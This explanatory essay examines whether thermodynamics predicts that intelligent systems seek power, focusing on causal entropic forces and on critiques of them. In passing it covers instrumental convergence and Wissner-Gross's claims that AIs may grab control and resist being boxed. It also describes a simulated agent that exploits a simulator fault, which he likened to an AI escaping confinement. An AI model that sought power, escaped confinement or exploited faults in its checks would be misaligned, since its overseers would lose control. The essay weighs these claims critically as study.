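# Do the laws of thermodynamics and statistical physics predict that intelligent systems seek power?

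## What would it mean for physics to predict power-seeking?

Thermodynamics is the physics of heat, work and energy. Statistical mechanics explains its laws by counting the ways atoms and molecules can be arranged. Both fields developed through the study of engines and gases, but some physicists and technologists have since used them to explain life and intelligence. A few argue that intelligent beings' drive to gain resources and control follows from principles about entropy. The physicist and computer scientist Alex Wissner-Gross gave one version of this argument in a public talk, describing intelligence as a force that acts to maximise future freedom of action. Other versions start from how fast systems produce entropy (maximum entropy production), or from how driven matter absorbs and dissipates energy (the physicist Jeremy England's proposal of dissipative adaptation).

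Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have reached a similar conclusion with hardly any physics. They argue that an agent with almost any goal would find power useful. Whether physics adds to that argument depends on which physical principle a writer uses and exactly what the writer thinks it predicts.

### Counting arrangements

A full description of four coins in a row gives the face of every coin, for instance heads, tails, heads, heads. Physicists call such a description a microstate, and four coins have 16 of them. A coarser description, called a macrostate, gives only the number of heads. Four coins have five macrostates, since the number of heads can be anything from zero to four.

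| Macrostate (number of heads) | Microstates | W (how many) | ln W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | HHHH | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | HHHT, HHTH, HTHH, THHH | 4 | 1.39 |
| 2 | HHTT, HTHT, HTTH, THHT, THTH, TTHH | 6 | 1.79 |
| 1 | HTTT, THTT, TTHT, TTTH | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0 | TTTT | 1 | 0 |

The entropy of a macrostate measures this count. Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microstates, ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. For a gas, the microstate consists of the position and velocity of every molecule, and the macrostate consists of a few large-scale quantities such as volume and pressure. *On the statistical mechanics of life* (Jeffery, Pollack and Rovelli, 2019) also treats an organism's structure and the chemical composition of its cells as macroscopic variables.

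If we start with four heads and toss one randomly chosen coin again at each step, the first step leads to three heads half the time. From there, the chance of moving on to two heads is 3/8, and the chance of going back to four is 1/8. The coins tend toward a mixture only because more arrangements are mixed. Four coins will still all show heads about one step in 16. With 100 coins, this falls to about one in 10³⁰, and a glass of water contains far more than 100 molecules. According to the second law of thermodynamics, which generalises this, the total entropy of an isolated system does not, on average, decrease. The argument depends on a low-entropy start, and Jeffery and colleagues take the low entropy of the early universe as given and do not try to explain it.

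Organised structure can form while entropy rises, so a physical account of intelligence does not have to begin by explaining away a conflict with the second law. Popular accounts often describe entropy as disorder, which makes any organised thing, including a brain, look like an exception to the law. Jeffery and colleagues give a counterexample in which heavy balls bounce around in a closed box. Each bounce turns a little of their motion into heat, and eventually they all lie on the floor. The balls are in better order than before, yet the entropy has gone up. If the lost energy of motion is E and the temperature is T, the number of ways of sharing that energy among the molecules has grown by a factor of roughly e^(E/kT), which far outweighs the loss of possible positions for the balls. Oil separating from water is a similar case.

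### Free energy, dissipation and steady states

The law concerns total entropy, so one part of a system can lose entropy as long as the rest gains at least as much. Refrigerators and growing plants both work this way, and both run on free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do work. At a fixed temperature T, we can write it as F = U − TS, where U is the energy and S is the entropy. Jeffery and colleagues describe free energy as a measure of how much entropy a system can still gain. Dissipation is the irreversible conversion of free energy into heat. For example, a weight can do useful work by turning a generator as it slowly sinks, but if it is dropped on the floor, all of that energy is dissipated.

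Entropy production is the rate at which a process creates entropy. For example, a metal bar might carry 100 joules of heat each second from a hot block at 400 kelvin to a cold block at 300 kelvin. The entropy each block gains or loses is the heat divided by the block's temperature. Each second the hot block loses 0.25 joules per kelvin and the cold block gains about 0.33, so the process creates about 0.08 joules per kelvin of entropy.

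If a heater and a cooler hold the two blocks at their temperatures, the temperature at each point along the bar soon stops changing, although heat still flows through it. This is a nonequilibrium steady state, a condition that stays constant only because energy or matter keeps passing through. A resting animal is roughly in such a state, and it stays there only as long as it has food and air. At equilibrium, by contrast, nothing flows and entropy production is zero.

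### Three principles that share a word

Arguments about physics and intelligence draw on three different principles that involve entropy: the second law of thermodynamics, the maximum entropy production principle and maximum entropy inference.

The second law implies the direction of time "but not its speed" (Attard, 2012, *Optimising Principle for Non-Equilibrium Phase Transitions and Pattern Formation*). The coins show why, since the table of counts would be the same whether someone tossed a coin again every second or every century.

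A sealed battery shows that the amount of entropy a system could gain doesn't determine how fast it gains it. If a cell stores 10,000 joules of free energy at 300 kelvin, in the range of an ordinary household battery, turning all of it into heat would raise the total entropy by about 33 joules per kelvin. The flat condition therefore has more microstates than the charged one by a factor of e raised to the power 2.4 × 10²⁴. But according to Battery University, an industry reference site, an alkaline cell on the shelf loses only 2–3% of its charge a year, and a lithium-metal cell about 10% in five years. Warming a battery by 10 °C typically doubles the rate of loss, while barely changing how much entropy there is to gain. A wire across the terminals will drain the same cell within hours.

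Thermal batteries are a more extreme case. Their electrolyte, the material that carries charged atoms between the two sides of the battery, is a solid salt. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which develops such batteries, explains that they stay inactive in storage until a heat source melts the salt, suddenly activating them. Wesolowski, Perdue and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories report that users often keep them for decades.

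Physicists call a state like the charged battery's metastable, meaning that it lasts even though a state of higher entropy exists. Jeffery and colleagues use the example of a pile of wood in a room full of air. Burning the wood would greatly increase entropy, but the microstates of unburnt wood connect to those of ash and smoke only through a narrow gap, which the system rarely passes through by random motion. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) gives two more examples, diamond and a mixture of oxygen and hydrogen at room temperature. In all these cases, how fast entropy rises depends on the gap and on whatever opens it, such as a match, a wire or, in a living cell, an enzyme.

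The maximum entropy production principle proposes that, among the states or paths open to it, a driven system takes the one that produces entropy fastest. For example, a layer of fluid heated from below can pass the heat upward by conduction or by one of several patterns of rolling currents. All of these obey the second law, but the principle predicts that the fluid will adopt the one that carries the most heat. The principle is disputed. Attard describes one school that says entropy production is maximised and another that says it is minimised, and rejects both in favour of a different rule. (The chemist Ilya Prigogine's minimum entropy production principle is a narrower result, for steady states close to equilibrium under fixed constraints.) One can also hold that the second law drives life without accepting any principle about maximum rates, and Jeffery and colleagues state in a note that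 this is their position.

Maximum entropy inference is a rule of reasoning that the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. Here entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and is defined as H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible outcomes. When W outcomes are equally likely, H equals ln W, the same quantity as in the coin table, which links the two uses of the word "entropy". Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution with the highest H among all those that fit what we know, because any other would assume information we don't have.

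Suppose, for example, that we know only that many rolls of a die averaged 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. The rule then assigns a probability of about 0.05 to a one, rising steadily to about 0.35 for a six. These probabilities are what a careful reasoner should expect, but calculating them has no effect on the die. If later rolls don't match them, the reasoner has missed some fact about the die.

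The distinction is easy to keep with coins and dice. It gets harder when the distribution is over a physical system's possible futures, as in Wissner-Gross's theory of causal entropic forces, because a formula for how uncertain an observer should be about those futures can look much like a formula for what moves the system.

### Power and instrumental convergence

In physics, power is energy per unit of time, measured in watts. In the debate about artificial intelligence, power means an agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including through resources and control over others. An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. The Sun emits nearly 4 × 10²⁶ watts but has no power in the second sense, while a head of government has a lot of it with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a mathematical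 version of the second meaning, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which power is roughly an agent's ability to achieve valuable states in the future. From here on, "power" has the second meaning unless stated otherwise.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued for an early form of the thesis. It used "drives" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording, and credited Omohundro with the pioneering work.

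Thorstad points out that the thesis makes two claims, that certain means would help with many goals and that agents will pursue those means. The second claim does not follow from the first. For example, money would help most people with most of what they want, but few people rob banks to get it.

Physics appears in this literature as a list of useful resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, names the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and Bostrom's list is nearly the same. Neither bases the argument on a law of thermodynamics. Omohundro draws on the economics of rational choice, and Bostrom reasons about means and ends.

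### What physics might support

A bacterium swimming toward sugar is a simple example of resource-seeking. Someone who connects this behavior to physics could be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

The boldest claim is that a physical tendency drives systems toward power, whether or not anyone designed them to seek it. On this tendency claim, the bacterium is one instance of something that matter does in general. But the bacterium is poor evidence for the claim, since natural selection already offers an explanation: ancestors that found sugar left more descendants. Supporting the claim requires either a derivation from accepted laws that does not assume the tendency, or measurements on matter that neither engineers nor natural selection have shaped. It also requires an estimate of how fast the tendency acts, because a tendency too weak to overcome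 the kind of barrier that keeps a battery charged would predict little about what systems actually do. Finally, it requires a link between the physical quantity and power. A forest fire dissipates free energy far faster than a forester does, so a proof that matter tends toward faster dissipation would not show that it tends toward power.

A more modest claim is that an agent designed to maximise an entropy-like quantity, such as the spread of futures it could still reach, seeks power. We can test this by building or simulating such agents and observing what they do. The tests should cover many environments and many settings of the quantity, especially how far ahead the agent looks. They should also include situations in which keeping an agent's own options open and gaining control over others require different actions, because it might do the first without the second. A positive result would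 show that agents designed with this objective seek power, but not that undesigned matter has the same objective.

Another claim is that any agent needs physical resources. A bacterium must take in free energy or die, and a computer must draw current. Support for this claim would come from lower limits on the energy, matter and time an agent needs to sense, remember and act, derived from physical law and checked by experiment. It would also help to know how far above those limits real agents operate. But a minimum requirement does not by itself give an agent a reason to want more than the minimum. A pocket calculator needs energy but doesn't try to get more of it. To conclude that an agent will seek power, we must add that more resources would help it achieve its goals and that it will act on this.

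The three claims would also affect the argument for instrumental convergence differently. The resource claim would support one of its premises, that free energy and matter are useful for nearly any goal. The design claim would add a particular class of agents to those already discussed. The tendency claim would depart further from the argument, since Omohundro and Bostrom both start from agents that have goals, and a general physical tendency would apply even to systems without them.

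## How are causal entropic forces supposed to produce intelligence?

*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013), published in *Physical Review Letters*, presents a new kind of force as a first step toward a formal physical link between intelligence and the maximisation of entropy. In the paper's simulations, this force made discs use tools and cooperate. Physicists already knew of forces that arise from the entropy of a system's present arrangement, and the paper extends the idea to the system's possible futures.

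### Entropy as a source of force

The standard example of an entropic force is the pull of a stretched polymer, a long molecule whose links can turn freely. *On the Origin of Gravity and the Laws of Newton* (Verlinde, 2010), which Wissner-Gross and Freer cite for entropic forces, explains that every shape of the chain has the same energy, but far more shapes are crumpled than stretched. In a warm liquid, the surrounding molecules keep knocking the links about, so the chain tends to crumple, and anyone holding its ends apart feels a pull.

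Four coins can stand in for a chain of four links, with heads for a link that points right and tails for one that points left. The fully stretched chain has one arrangement. If one link points the other way, the ends are two link-lengths apart and there are four arrangements. With two links each way the ends meet, and there are six. Pulling the ends from zero to two link-lengths apart therefore lowers the entropy by k ln(6/4), or about 0.41k, and stretching the chain fully lowers it by another 1.39k. Multiplying the loss of entropy by the temperature and dividing by the distance gives the average force. For links one nanometre long at 300 kelvin, this is about 0.8 piconewtons over the first part of the stretch and 2.9 over the second. (A piconewton is 10⁻¹² newtons.)

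The general formula is

F = T ∇S

where T is the temperature of the surroundings. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises. An entropic force points toward higher entropy and is proportional to temperature, and as Verlinde notes, no fundamental field lies behind it. The pull on the polymer is a summary of countless molecular knocks. A physicist who could follow every knock would not need to add an entropic force as well.

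### From arrangements to futures

For the polymer, a microstate is an arrangement at one moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer instead calculate entropy over whole paths, so a microstate is everything the system does from now until a time τ later. All the possible paths that start from the same present state make up one macrostate.

Suppose a walker moves at random along a corridor of five squares. At each step it goes left or right with equal chance, except that at either end it can only turn back. If we look two steps ahead, a walker on the middle square has four possible paths, each with probability 1/4, so the entropy of its future is ln 4, or about 1.39. A walker on an end square has only two possible paths, each with probability 1/2, so the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. For the squares in between, it is about 1.04. A force toward higher path entropy would therefore push the walker toward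 the middle of the corridor. If we look only one step ahead, the entropy is 0.69 for all three inner squares and zero for the end squares, so the force would push the walker only when it was on an end square.

(The example works because the walls take away a random choice. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that when the noise is the same in every state, as in the paper's own simulations, the force comes out as zero.)

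A real object can follow a continuous range of paths, so an integral replaces the sum. Causal path entropy is

S_c(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

Here x(0) is the present state, x(t) is a path leading from it, and Dx(t) means that the integral runs over all such paths. Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability of a path given the present state, allowing for everything the environment might do in the meantime. Apart from the constant k, this is the familiar −Σ p ln p applied to futures. The causal entropic force then has the same form as the force on the polymer:

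F(X, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

Physicists had already defined entropies over paths, using macrostates that could extend over time, such as an average along the path. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the gradients of these entropies in general describe only a system's large-scale behaviour. They say that because their own macrostates depend only on the present state, the gradient always exists and can be treated "as a real microscopic force". This makes the force well defined, but the definition of S_c does not by itself provide a mechanism by which possible futures would push on a present object. In the polymer's case, collisions with the surrounding molecules produce the pull.

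### Strength and horizon

The formula has two free parameters. The causal path temperature T_c sets how strongly the force acts, and τ sets how far into the future the paths extend. T_c has units of temperature so that the formula gives a force, but it is separate from the temperature of the surroundings. Wissner-Gross and Freer also suggest interpreting T_c as the rate at which paths in an imaginary collection turn into one another, much as a polymer keeps changing shape.

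"Causal Entropic Forces" lists three cases in which the force vanishes. On an endless plane where the same laws hold everywhere, every position offers the same variety of futures, so the system isn't pushed in any direction. When the time horizon τ shrinks to zero, there are no future paths to count. The force also disappears if the system and its environment are both deterministic, because only one path leads from each state.

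A chess player may have thirty legal moves, but nothing in chess is random, so causal path entropy would not reflect those options unless we modelled the player's moves as random. It measures the variety of futures that chance could produce, which is not quite what people usually mean by freedom of action.

To simulate the force, Wissner-Gross and Freer therefore needed a source of randomness. They connected the parts of the system that the force would act on to a heat reservoir at temperature T_r, which gives each of these parts a new random push at short regular intervals. Within each interval, the system follows ordinary mechanics.

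The gradient measures how path entropy changes when the starting position shifts slightly. The probability of a whole path is a product with one factor for each interval, and in their derivation only the first factor varies with the starting position. That factor is a bell curve, and its slope is proportional to the first random push, f(0). Substituting this into the definition gives their final formula:

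F = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

Each possible future begins with a small random push in some direction. The formula averages these first pushes, giving more weight to those that lead to more varied long-term paths. If pushes to the left lead to more varied futures, the average points left, and the program pushes the object left. The formula counts variation in every part of the system, including parts that the force does not act on directly.

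A computer can't follow every path, so Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017) sampled them in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*. They generated random hypothetical paths from each agent's position and scored each path by how widely it spread out. In their version, the first push of a path with twice the average spread has a weight of ln 2, or 0.69, and that of a path with half the average spread has a weight of −0.69. The sum of the weighted pushes determines how the agent moves. In a simulation of 800 disc-shaped agents, the arrangement of the agents depended heavily on how far the hypothetical paths reached. The agents stayed scattered at random when the paths reached 0.8 disc diameters, but formed short chains at 3.2, a labyrinth at 5.6 and a pattern of cells at 10.8.

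Hornischer and colleagues interpret the strength of the force as an agent's "cognitive competence". Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, describes an agent that estimates causal path entropy at its current position and follows the gradient. In both descriptions, an agent calculates the force, which makes it more a design for agents than a general property of matter.

### Four simulations

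Wissner-Gross and Freer tried the force on four simple mechanical systems. In the simplest, it pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box toward the centre, the point farthest from the walls. They compared this with ordinary diffusion, in which the particle's average position would also drift toward the centre but its most likely position would stay where it started.

The next system was a cart with a pole hanging down from it. The force acted only on the cart, yet the cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain informally that the cart can move the pole to any other angle with less energy when the pole starts upright, so more futures are within reach. Spinning the pole would also take it through many angles, but always in one direction, which limits the variety of its angular momentum. Earlier research had shown that random shaking can help steady an upright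 pole, but here the possibility of future shaking was enough to bring the pole up from below.

Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled the tool puzzle on experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disc represented the animal, and a small disc lay inside a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. Another small disc, the potential tool, lay outside. The force acted on the large disc, which knocked the tool into the tube. The tool then hit the trapped disc and released it. The large disc could then bump the freed disc around, which they call a sort of "play".

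The cooperation puzzle was based on experiments in which two animals must pull both ends of a rope together to get food. Two discs in separate compartments each had a small handle, and a string joined the handles. The string ran around a movable bar that held a target disc out of reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling separately. They also placed the two discs unevenly, so that one could lose the string if they did not coordinate their timing. The causal entropic force acted on each disc independently. The discs first lined up, then pushed both handles down together, which brought the target within reach of both.

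In all four systems, non-trivial behaviour appeared when the energy kT_c was greater than the typical energy of the system's own motion and the horizon τ was longer than the system's typical timescale. For the hanging pole, these are the energy needed to lift it and the time it would take to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

For a real pole one metre long with a mass of 100 grams, these thresholds would be about one joule and one second. A horizon of one second is modest, but for kT_c to equal one joule, T_c would have to be about 7 × 10²² kelvin. The centre of the Sun is at about 1.5 × 10⁷ kelvin. Unlike T in the polymer formula, which is the measurable temperature of the liquid, T_c in the simulations is a number that the programmers choose, and the behaviour appears when they choose a large one.

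The software, called Entropica, has an objective, which is to raise causal path entropy, although Wissner-Gross emphasised that nobody gave it a goal. He said in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) that it "self-determines what its own objective is". Nobody told it to balance a pole or free a disc, and it is surprising that one formula led to both. But the programmers also decided how far ahead it looked, which objects it could push and which objects' movements counted. Freeing the trapped disc raised the entropy because that disc's possible movements were part of the total.

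### The appeal to maximum entropy production

To explain why anything in nature should behave like Entropica, Wissner-Gross and Freer begin their derivation from what they call a "bias towards maximum instantaneous entropy production" in systems away from equilibrium. They cite a 2006 review by the physicists Martyushev and Seleznev for this. They then propose to extend the bias, so that a system would maximise entropy production over the whole period up to a future horizon and not just from moment to moment. From there they move to the entropy of paths.

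"Causal Entropic Forces" starts from the disputed maximum entropy production principle. Even if the principle holds, extending it to the future is a further assumption. A heated layer of fluid might settle into whichever pattern of currents carries the most heat now, but this gives no reason to expect it to carry less heat now in order to carry more later. The cart and pole example requires a similar tradeoff, because the pole must swing back and forth before it can stand upright.

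The move to paths also replaces entropy production with a different quantity, the variety of possible futures. A gas at equilibrium produces no entropy, yet its molecules can follow an enormous variety of paths. A bias toward producing entropy would therefore not necessarily be a bias toward keeping many futures open.

Wissner-Gross and Freer are fairly careful about the status of the idea, calling it a "potentially general" model of adaptive behaviour. According to Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013), they proposed that the force exists and built simulations that took it into account. Other coverage made it sound more like a discovery about matter. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) wrote that they had found a "law" (his quotation marks) that enables inanimate objects to maximise their future options. In the simulations, though, the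 discs moved because a program calculated their possible futures and then pushed them.

### Claims about control and confinement

The paper contains little about power. Near the end, Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that we might view agents driven by these forces as "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for material resources. They also mention that causal entropy might offer a physical definition of wealth. None of the four simulations tested such competition, and in the only one with two discs driven by these forces, the discs cooperated.

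Wissner-Gross went much further in a 2013 interview, io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*. He suggested that intelligence may emerge "from the effort of trying to take control of the world", or more specifically of all possible futures. This would reverse the usual story, in which people build an intelligent machine and it then decides to take over the world. He also said that AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning confined so that they can't affect the outside world. He thought it conceivable that an AI able to rewrite itself would keep getting better at maximising its future possibilities.

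In a November 2013 TEDx talk, *An equation for intelligence*, Wissner-Gross compared the formula to E = mc² and said that general intelligence may emerge from "control grabbing". He argued that the pursuit of goals follows as well, since an agent might go through a narrow tunnel, accepting fewer options for a while, to reach many more on the other side. The talk also showed Entropica playing Pong against itself, sending a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal and trading a simulated stock at a profit. None of these examples is among the paper's four systems.

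The claim about control needs more than the formula provides. A leaf in a gusty wind could follow far more paths over the next minute than a leaf under a stone, but it has no more influence over where it goes. High causal path entropy means that chance could lead to many different futures, whereas power means being able to bring about the future one wants. The two often go together, as they do for the cart that can bring its pole to any angle, but they can also come apart. (A related measure called empowerment counts only the variety that an agent's own actions can produce.)

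The simulations don't show control coming before intelligence either. Entropica must predict where different pushes would lead before it can push a disc usefully, and its programmers built in that ability to predict. Inside Science reported that the proposal requires a system to process information and predict futures very quickly before it can behave intelligently. If prediction is a large part of intelligence, the simulations start with much of what the theory is supposed to explain.

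The only literal box in the paper holds a particle, which moved to the middle and stayed away from the walls. This doesn't refute the claim about confinement, because the particle had no way out. If the box had a gap and the horizon was long enough, the formula could well favour going through it. Wissner-Gross's own evidence, which he described to io9, came from an earlier version of the balancing experiment, in which an agent on a pogo stick could "break" the simulation by pushing up and down repeatedly in a particular way. He likened this to an AI trying to escape from its box. But a program that maximises any score may exploit a fault in its simulator if doing so raises the score, so the episode is weak evidence for anything specific to entropy. It also doesn't show an agent resisting someone who was trying to contain it.

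Wissner-Gross did not conclude that such machines must be hostile. When io9 asked how friendly they would be, he said there was no universal answer yet, and pointed to the cooperation puzzle as a sign that competition is not inevitable. He was more optimistic in *Engines Of Freedom*, a 2015 essay for Edge, where he argued that machines seeking freedom should have great empathy for humans, because destructive acts are hard to reverse and so reduce future freedom. Yet a machine that locked people up might reduce their future freedom while increasing its own. The essay also suggests, for safety, designing machines to maximise humanity's freedom of action instead of their own. The formula allows either design, because the machine's builder chooses whose futures to count.

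## Is the derivation sound, and do causal entropic forces exist in nature?

In December 2013, eight months after "Causal Entropic Forces" appeared, Hilbert Kappen of Radboud University argued on mathematical grounds that the force in its simulations should have been zero. Other critics asked whether such a force would act on real objects even if the mathematics were correct.

### A sum of identical terms

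Kappen's argument begins with how uncertainty adds up over a sequence of random events. Our uncertainty about two steps equals our uncertainty about the first, plus our average uncertainty about the second once we know how the first turned out. This extends to any number of steps, as long as the process is Markov, meaning that the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. Leaving out Boltzmann's constant, the path entropy over T steps is

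S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + ⟨s₁(x₁)⟩ + … + ⟨s_(T−1)(x_(T−1))⟩

Here s_t(x) is the entropy of a single step from state x at time t. The angle brackets denote an average over the states the system might have reached by then.

In the simulations, each random push comes from a bell curve, and the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width. For one variable with variance ν, it is ½ ln(2πeν). Gravity, friction and the other mechanical forces shift the centre of the curve but not its width, and the heat reservoir gives pushes of the same typical size wherever the system is. As Kappen points out, each term in the sum therefore has the same value for every starting state. The path entropy has no gradient, so the force is zero for any values of T_c and τ.

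This is true even of the pole. Causal path entropy covers the whole path, and anyone who has followed the path so far already knows which way the pole is falling. Only the next push is uncertain, and it is just as uncertain for a hanging pole as for an upright one. The upright pole seems to have more varied futures because its final angle is harder to predict. A tiny push can send it falling either way, but barely moves a hanging pole.

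The final formula for the force, the weighted average of first pushes, gives the same result. For every push to the left there is an equally likely push to the right, and later pushes have the same probabilities in both cases, so the two contributions cancel.

### What happens at the walls

Walls could change this result, depending on how we treat them. In the corridor of five squares from earlier, a walker tries to go left or right at each step. The table gives the number of possible two-step paths from each square, with the entropy in brackets, under two rules for the walls.

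| Rule at the walls | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves into a wall are forbidden, and all remaining paths count equally | 2 (0.69) | 3 (1.10) | 4 (1.39) | 3 (1.10) | 2 (0.69) |
| A walker that moves into a wall stays put | 4 (1.39) | 4 (1.39) | 4 (1.39) | 4 (1.39) | 4 (1.39) |

Under the first rule, the middle square has the most futures, so the force points toward it. Under the second rule, there is no force anywhere. From square 1, for example, the walker can stay twice, stay and then move right, move right and come back, or move right twice, each with probability 1/4.

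Counting the allowed paths equally also creates a preference for the middle. Two of the three paths from square 2 begin with a step to the right, so if all three are equally likely, the walker steps away from the wall two times out of three, even without an added force. A reader commenting on Ball's first article about the paper noted that this resembles a known process, the maximal entropy random walk. That process concentrates a particle in the middle of a line between two walls, whereas ordinary diffusion eventually spreads it evenly.

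Wissner-Gross and Freer write that paths running outside the allowed region have probability zero, which could describe several kinds of wall. According to Kappen, their examples all use elastic walls, from which objects bounce without losing energy. No path leaves the region, so the condition holds automatically. But he argues that bouncing doesn't create a causal entropic force, because each path that bounces is the mirror image of one that would have carried on through the wall, so the wall doesn't change the number of paths.

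The mirror argument works if a path records velocity as well as position, as the paper's definition requires. A particle that has bounced off the wall may end up where a gentler push would have taken it, but it will be moving the other way, so the two paths are distinct. If a program recorded only positions, the two paths would merge. A particle touching the wall would then have ln 2 less entropy in its next step than a particle in the open, and the calculation would produce a force away from the wall. For the same reason, the walker in the earlier version of the corridor had fewer futures at the ends, where it could only turn back.

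Walls could also be absorbing, so that any path reaching one ends. Kappen accepts that path entropy could then vary from place to place, but says the behaviour would come entirely from the system's interaction with the walls. Absorbing walls would also cause a problem for the derivation. When Wissner-Gross and Freer differentiate the entropy, they drop a term for the change in the total probability of all paths as the starting point moves. The term is zero if the total is always one, but with absorbing walls the total depends on the starting point. In a corridor, for example, the chance of surviving two steps is 1/2 from an end square, 3/4 from the next square and 1 from the middle.

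Some later researchers explicitly chose absorbing walls. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an agent's goal is to maximize path entropy, and a cart and pole reach an absorbing state if the cart hits a border or the pole tilts by more than 36 degrees. Letting the pole fall ends all the agent's possible futures, so the goal clearly favors keeping the pole up.

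### Continuous time and hidden variables

Kappen also considers the case where time is continuous, so that the interval between random pushes shrinks to zero. Halving the interval lowers the entropy of each step by about 0.35 and doubles the number of steps. As the interval shrinks, the path entropy falls without limit, and the formula no longer gives a usable answer.

The usual remedy is relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system that has the same noise. For one variable, it is

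K(x₀) = ½ ⟨∫ (u²/ν) dt⟩

where u is the difference between the mechanical forces in the two systems. In control theory, K represents the cost of steering the reference system so that it behaves like the actual one. It can depend on the starting state, and Kappen says that its gradient may provide the reported force. But someone has to choose the reference system, and Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one. Different choices would give different forces on the same cart.

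The force may not vanish if the calculation leaves out some variables, because the path entropy splits into one-step terms only if the path includes everything that affects the next step. Kappen thinks this partial observation could explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle in a box or the balancing pole. He adds that the paper does not mention partial observation as a requirement. It would also be a strange requirement for a force of nature, because the force on a disc would depend on which variables someone chose to record.

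Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply to this objection, though I would expect a published objection this basic to draw one. Wissner-Gross's list of publications shows no reply among its entries up to 2020.

### Attempts to reproduce the simulations

If the exact force is zero, the behaviour in the simulations must come from how the program estimates the force. *Causal Entropic Forces: Intelligent Behaviour, Dynamics and Pattern Formation*, a master's thesis by Hornischer (2015), uses several versions of the particle in a box to show how much that behaviour depends on the estimate.

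The simplest version used a grid of squares. The program counted every path that avoided the walls and moved the particle in the direction with the most paths. Near a corner, with a horizon of three steps, 15 paths began with a step away from a given wall and nine with a step toward it. In a box ten squares wide, a horizon of five steps was enough for the particle to reach the middle and stay there. This matches the first row of the corridor table, as expected, because both use the same rule.

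Hornischer then changed the measure of variety to the total number of different squares visited by each randomly generated path. In a box five squares wide, a particle with a horizon of ten steps spent about half its time on the central square. With a horizon of 40 steps, it tended to stay near the walls. Hornischer's explanation is that a long path from the middle soon bounces back and crosses its own track, while a path that starts near a wall has more unvisited squares ahead of it. With much longer horizons, every path covered the whole box and the particle wandered at random.

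For continuous space, Hornischer scored each sampled path by how widely it spread out, and noted that many other choices were possible. The later simulation of 800 agents used the same method. As the sampled paths reached farther, the particle went from wandering to settling in the centre, then in the middle of one wall, and finally in a corner. Another version measured the spread of the particle's momentum instead. Bouncing off a wall reverses momentum, so momentum was more spread out along paths near a wall than along paths in the open. This would have drawn the particle toward the walls, so Hornischer reversed the sign of the force.

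In these programs, the position with "more varied futures" can be the centre, a wall or a corner, depending on how the programmer measures variety. The programs are not the original software, so we can't use them to determine what produced the 2013 results.

Hornischer also tested a small box connected to a much larger one by a narrow passage, using the version that counts visited squares. With a long horizon, the particle moved into the larger box. But when the passage was more than two squares long, the particle failed to get out within 25,000 steps for a range of shorter horizons, although a randomly moving particle did. Over these shorter horizons, entering the passage appeared to restrict the particle's future movement. The same rule could therefore lead a particle to escape or to stay in its box, depending on the horizon, which bears on Wissner-Gross's suggestion that such systems may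 resist confinement.

A programmer also tried to reproduce the particle in a box in the GitHub project *causal-entropic-forces* (2017). According to the project's notes, the code cannot do so reliably, and in one example the particle's next move points the wrong way. The programmer attributes this to an error in the code. The project is unfinished, so it is weak evidence against the original result.

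### Invented physics

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in *The New Yorker* in 2013. According to *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013), they objected that the physics was made up, since real particles do not obviously behave this way. Davis also thought that the paper hardly belonged in a physics journal.

Ball defended it as "what if" thinking, in which physicists explore what would happen if a system followed a different rule. He wrote that they often do this in cosmology and string theory, and that it helps them find out which features of a theory are essential. He also quoted Davis on the disagreement. Davis said that physicists may like a simple equation that gives rise to something resembling intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers want theories that explain or compute more than existing ones, and care little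 about simplicity.

Ball was less impressed by Wissner-Gross's promotional video for Entropica and its claim that the software could earn money trading stocks. He asked whether it had really made money or had just done reasonably well in a simple simulation. He concluded that Marcus and Davis's scepticism was understandable, and that their main target seemed to be these wider claims. His defence doesn't conflict with their point about real particles, because a "what if" model can be worth studying even if it describes nothing that exists. In his first article, Ball had already written that the researchers "just imposed" the force.

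Suppose a causal entropic force acted on dye in a glass of water, with T_c equal to the water's temperature. If path entropy were 0.69k higher in the middle of the glass than at the sides, as in the corridor where the walker had to turn back, the dye would be twice as concentrated in the middle. In fact, dye in still water spreads out evenly. A force with a much smaller T_c could escape notice, but the behaviour in the simulations appeared when T_c was large, so a force too weak to affect dye would be a poor candidate for the origin of intelligence.

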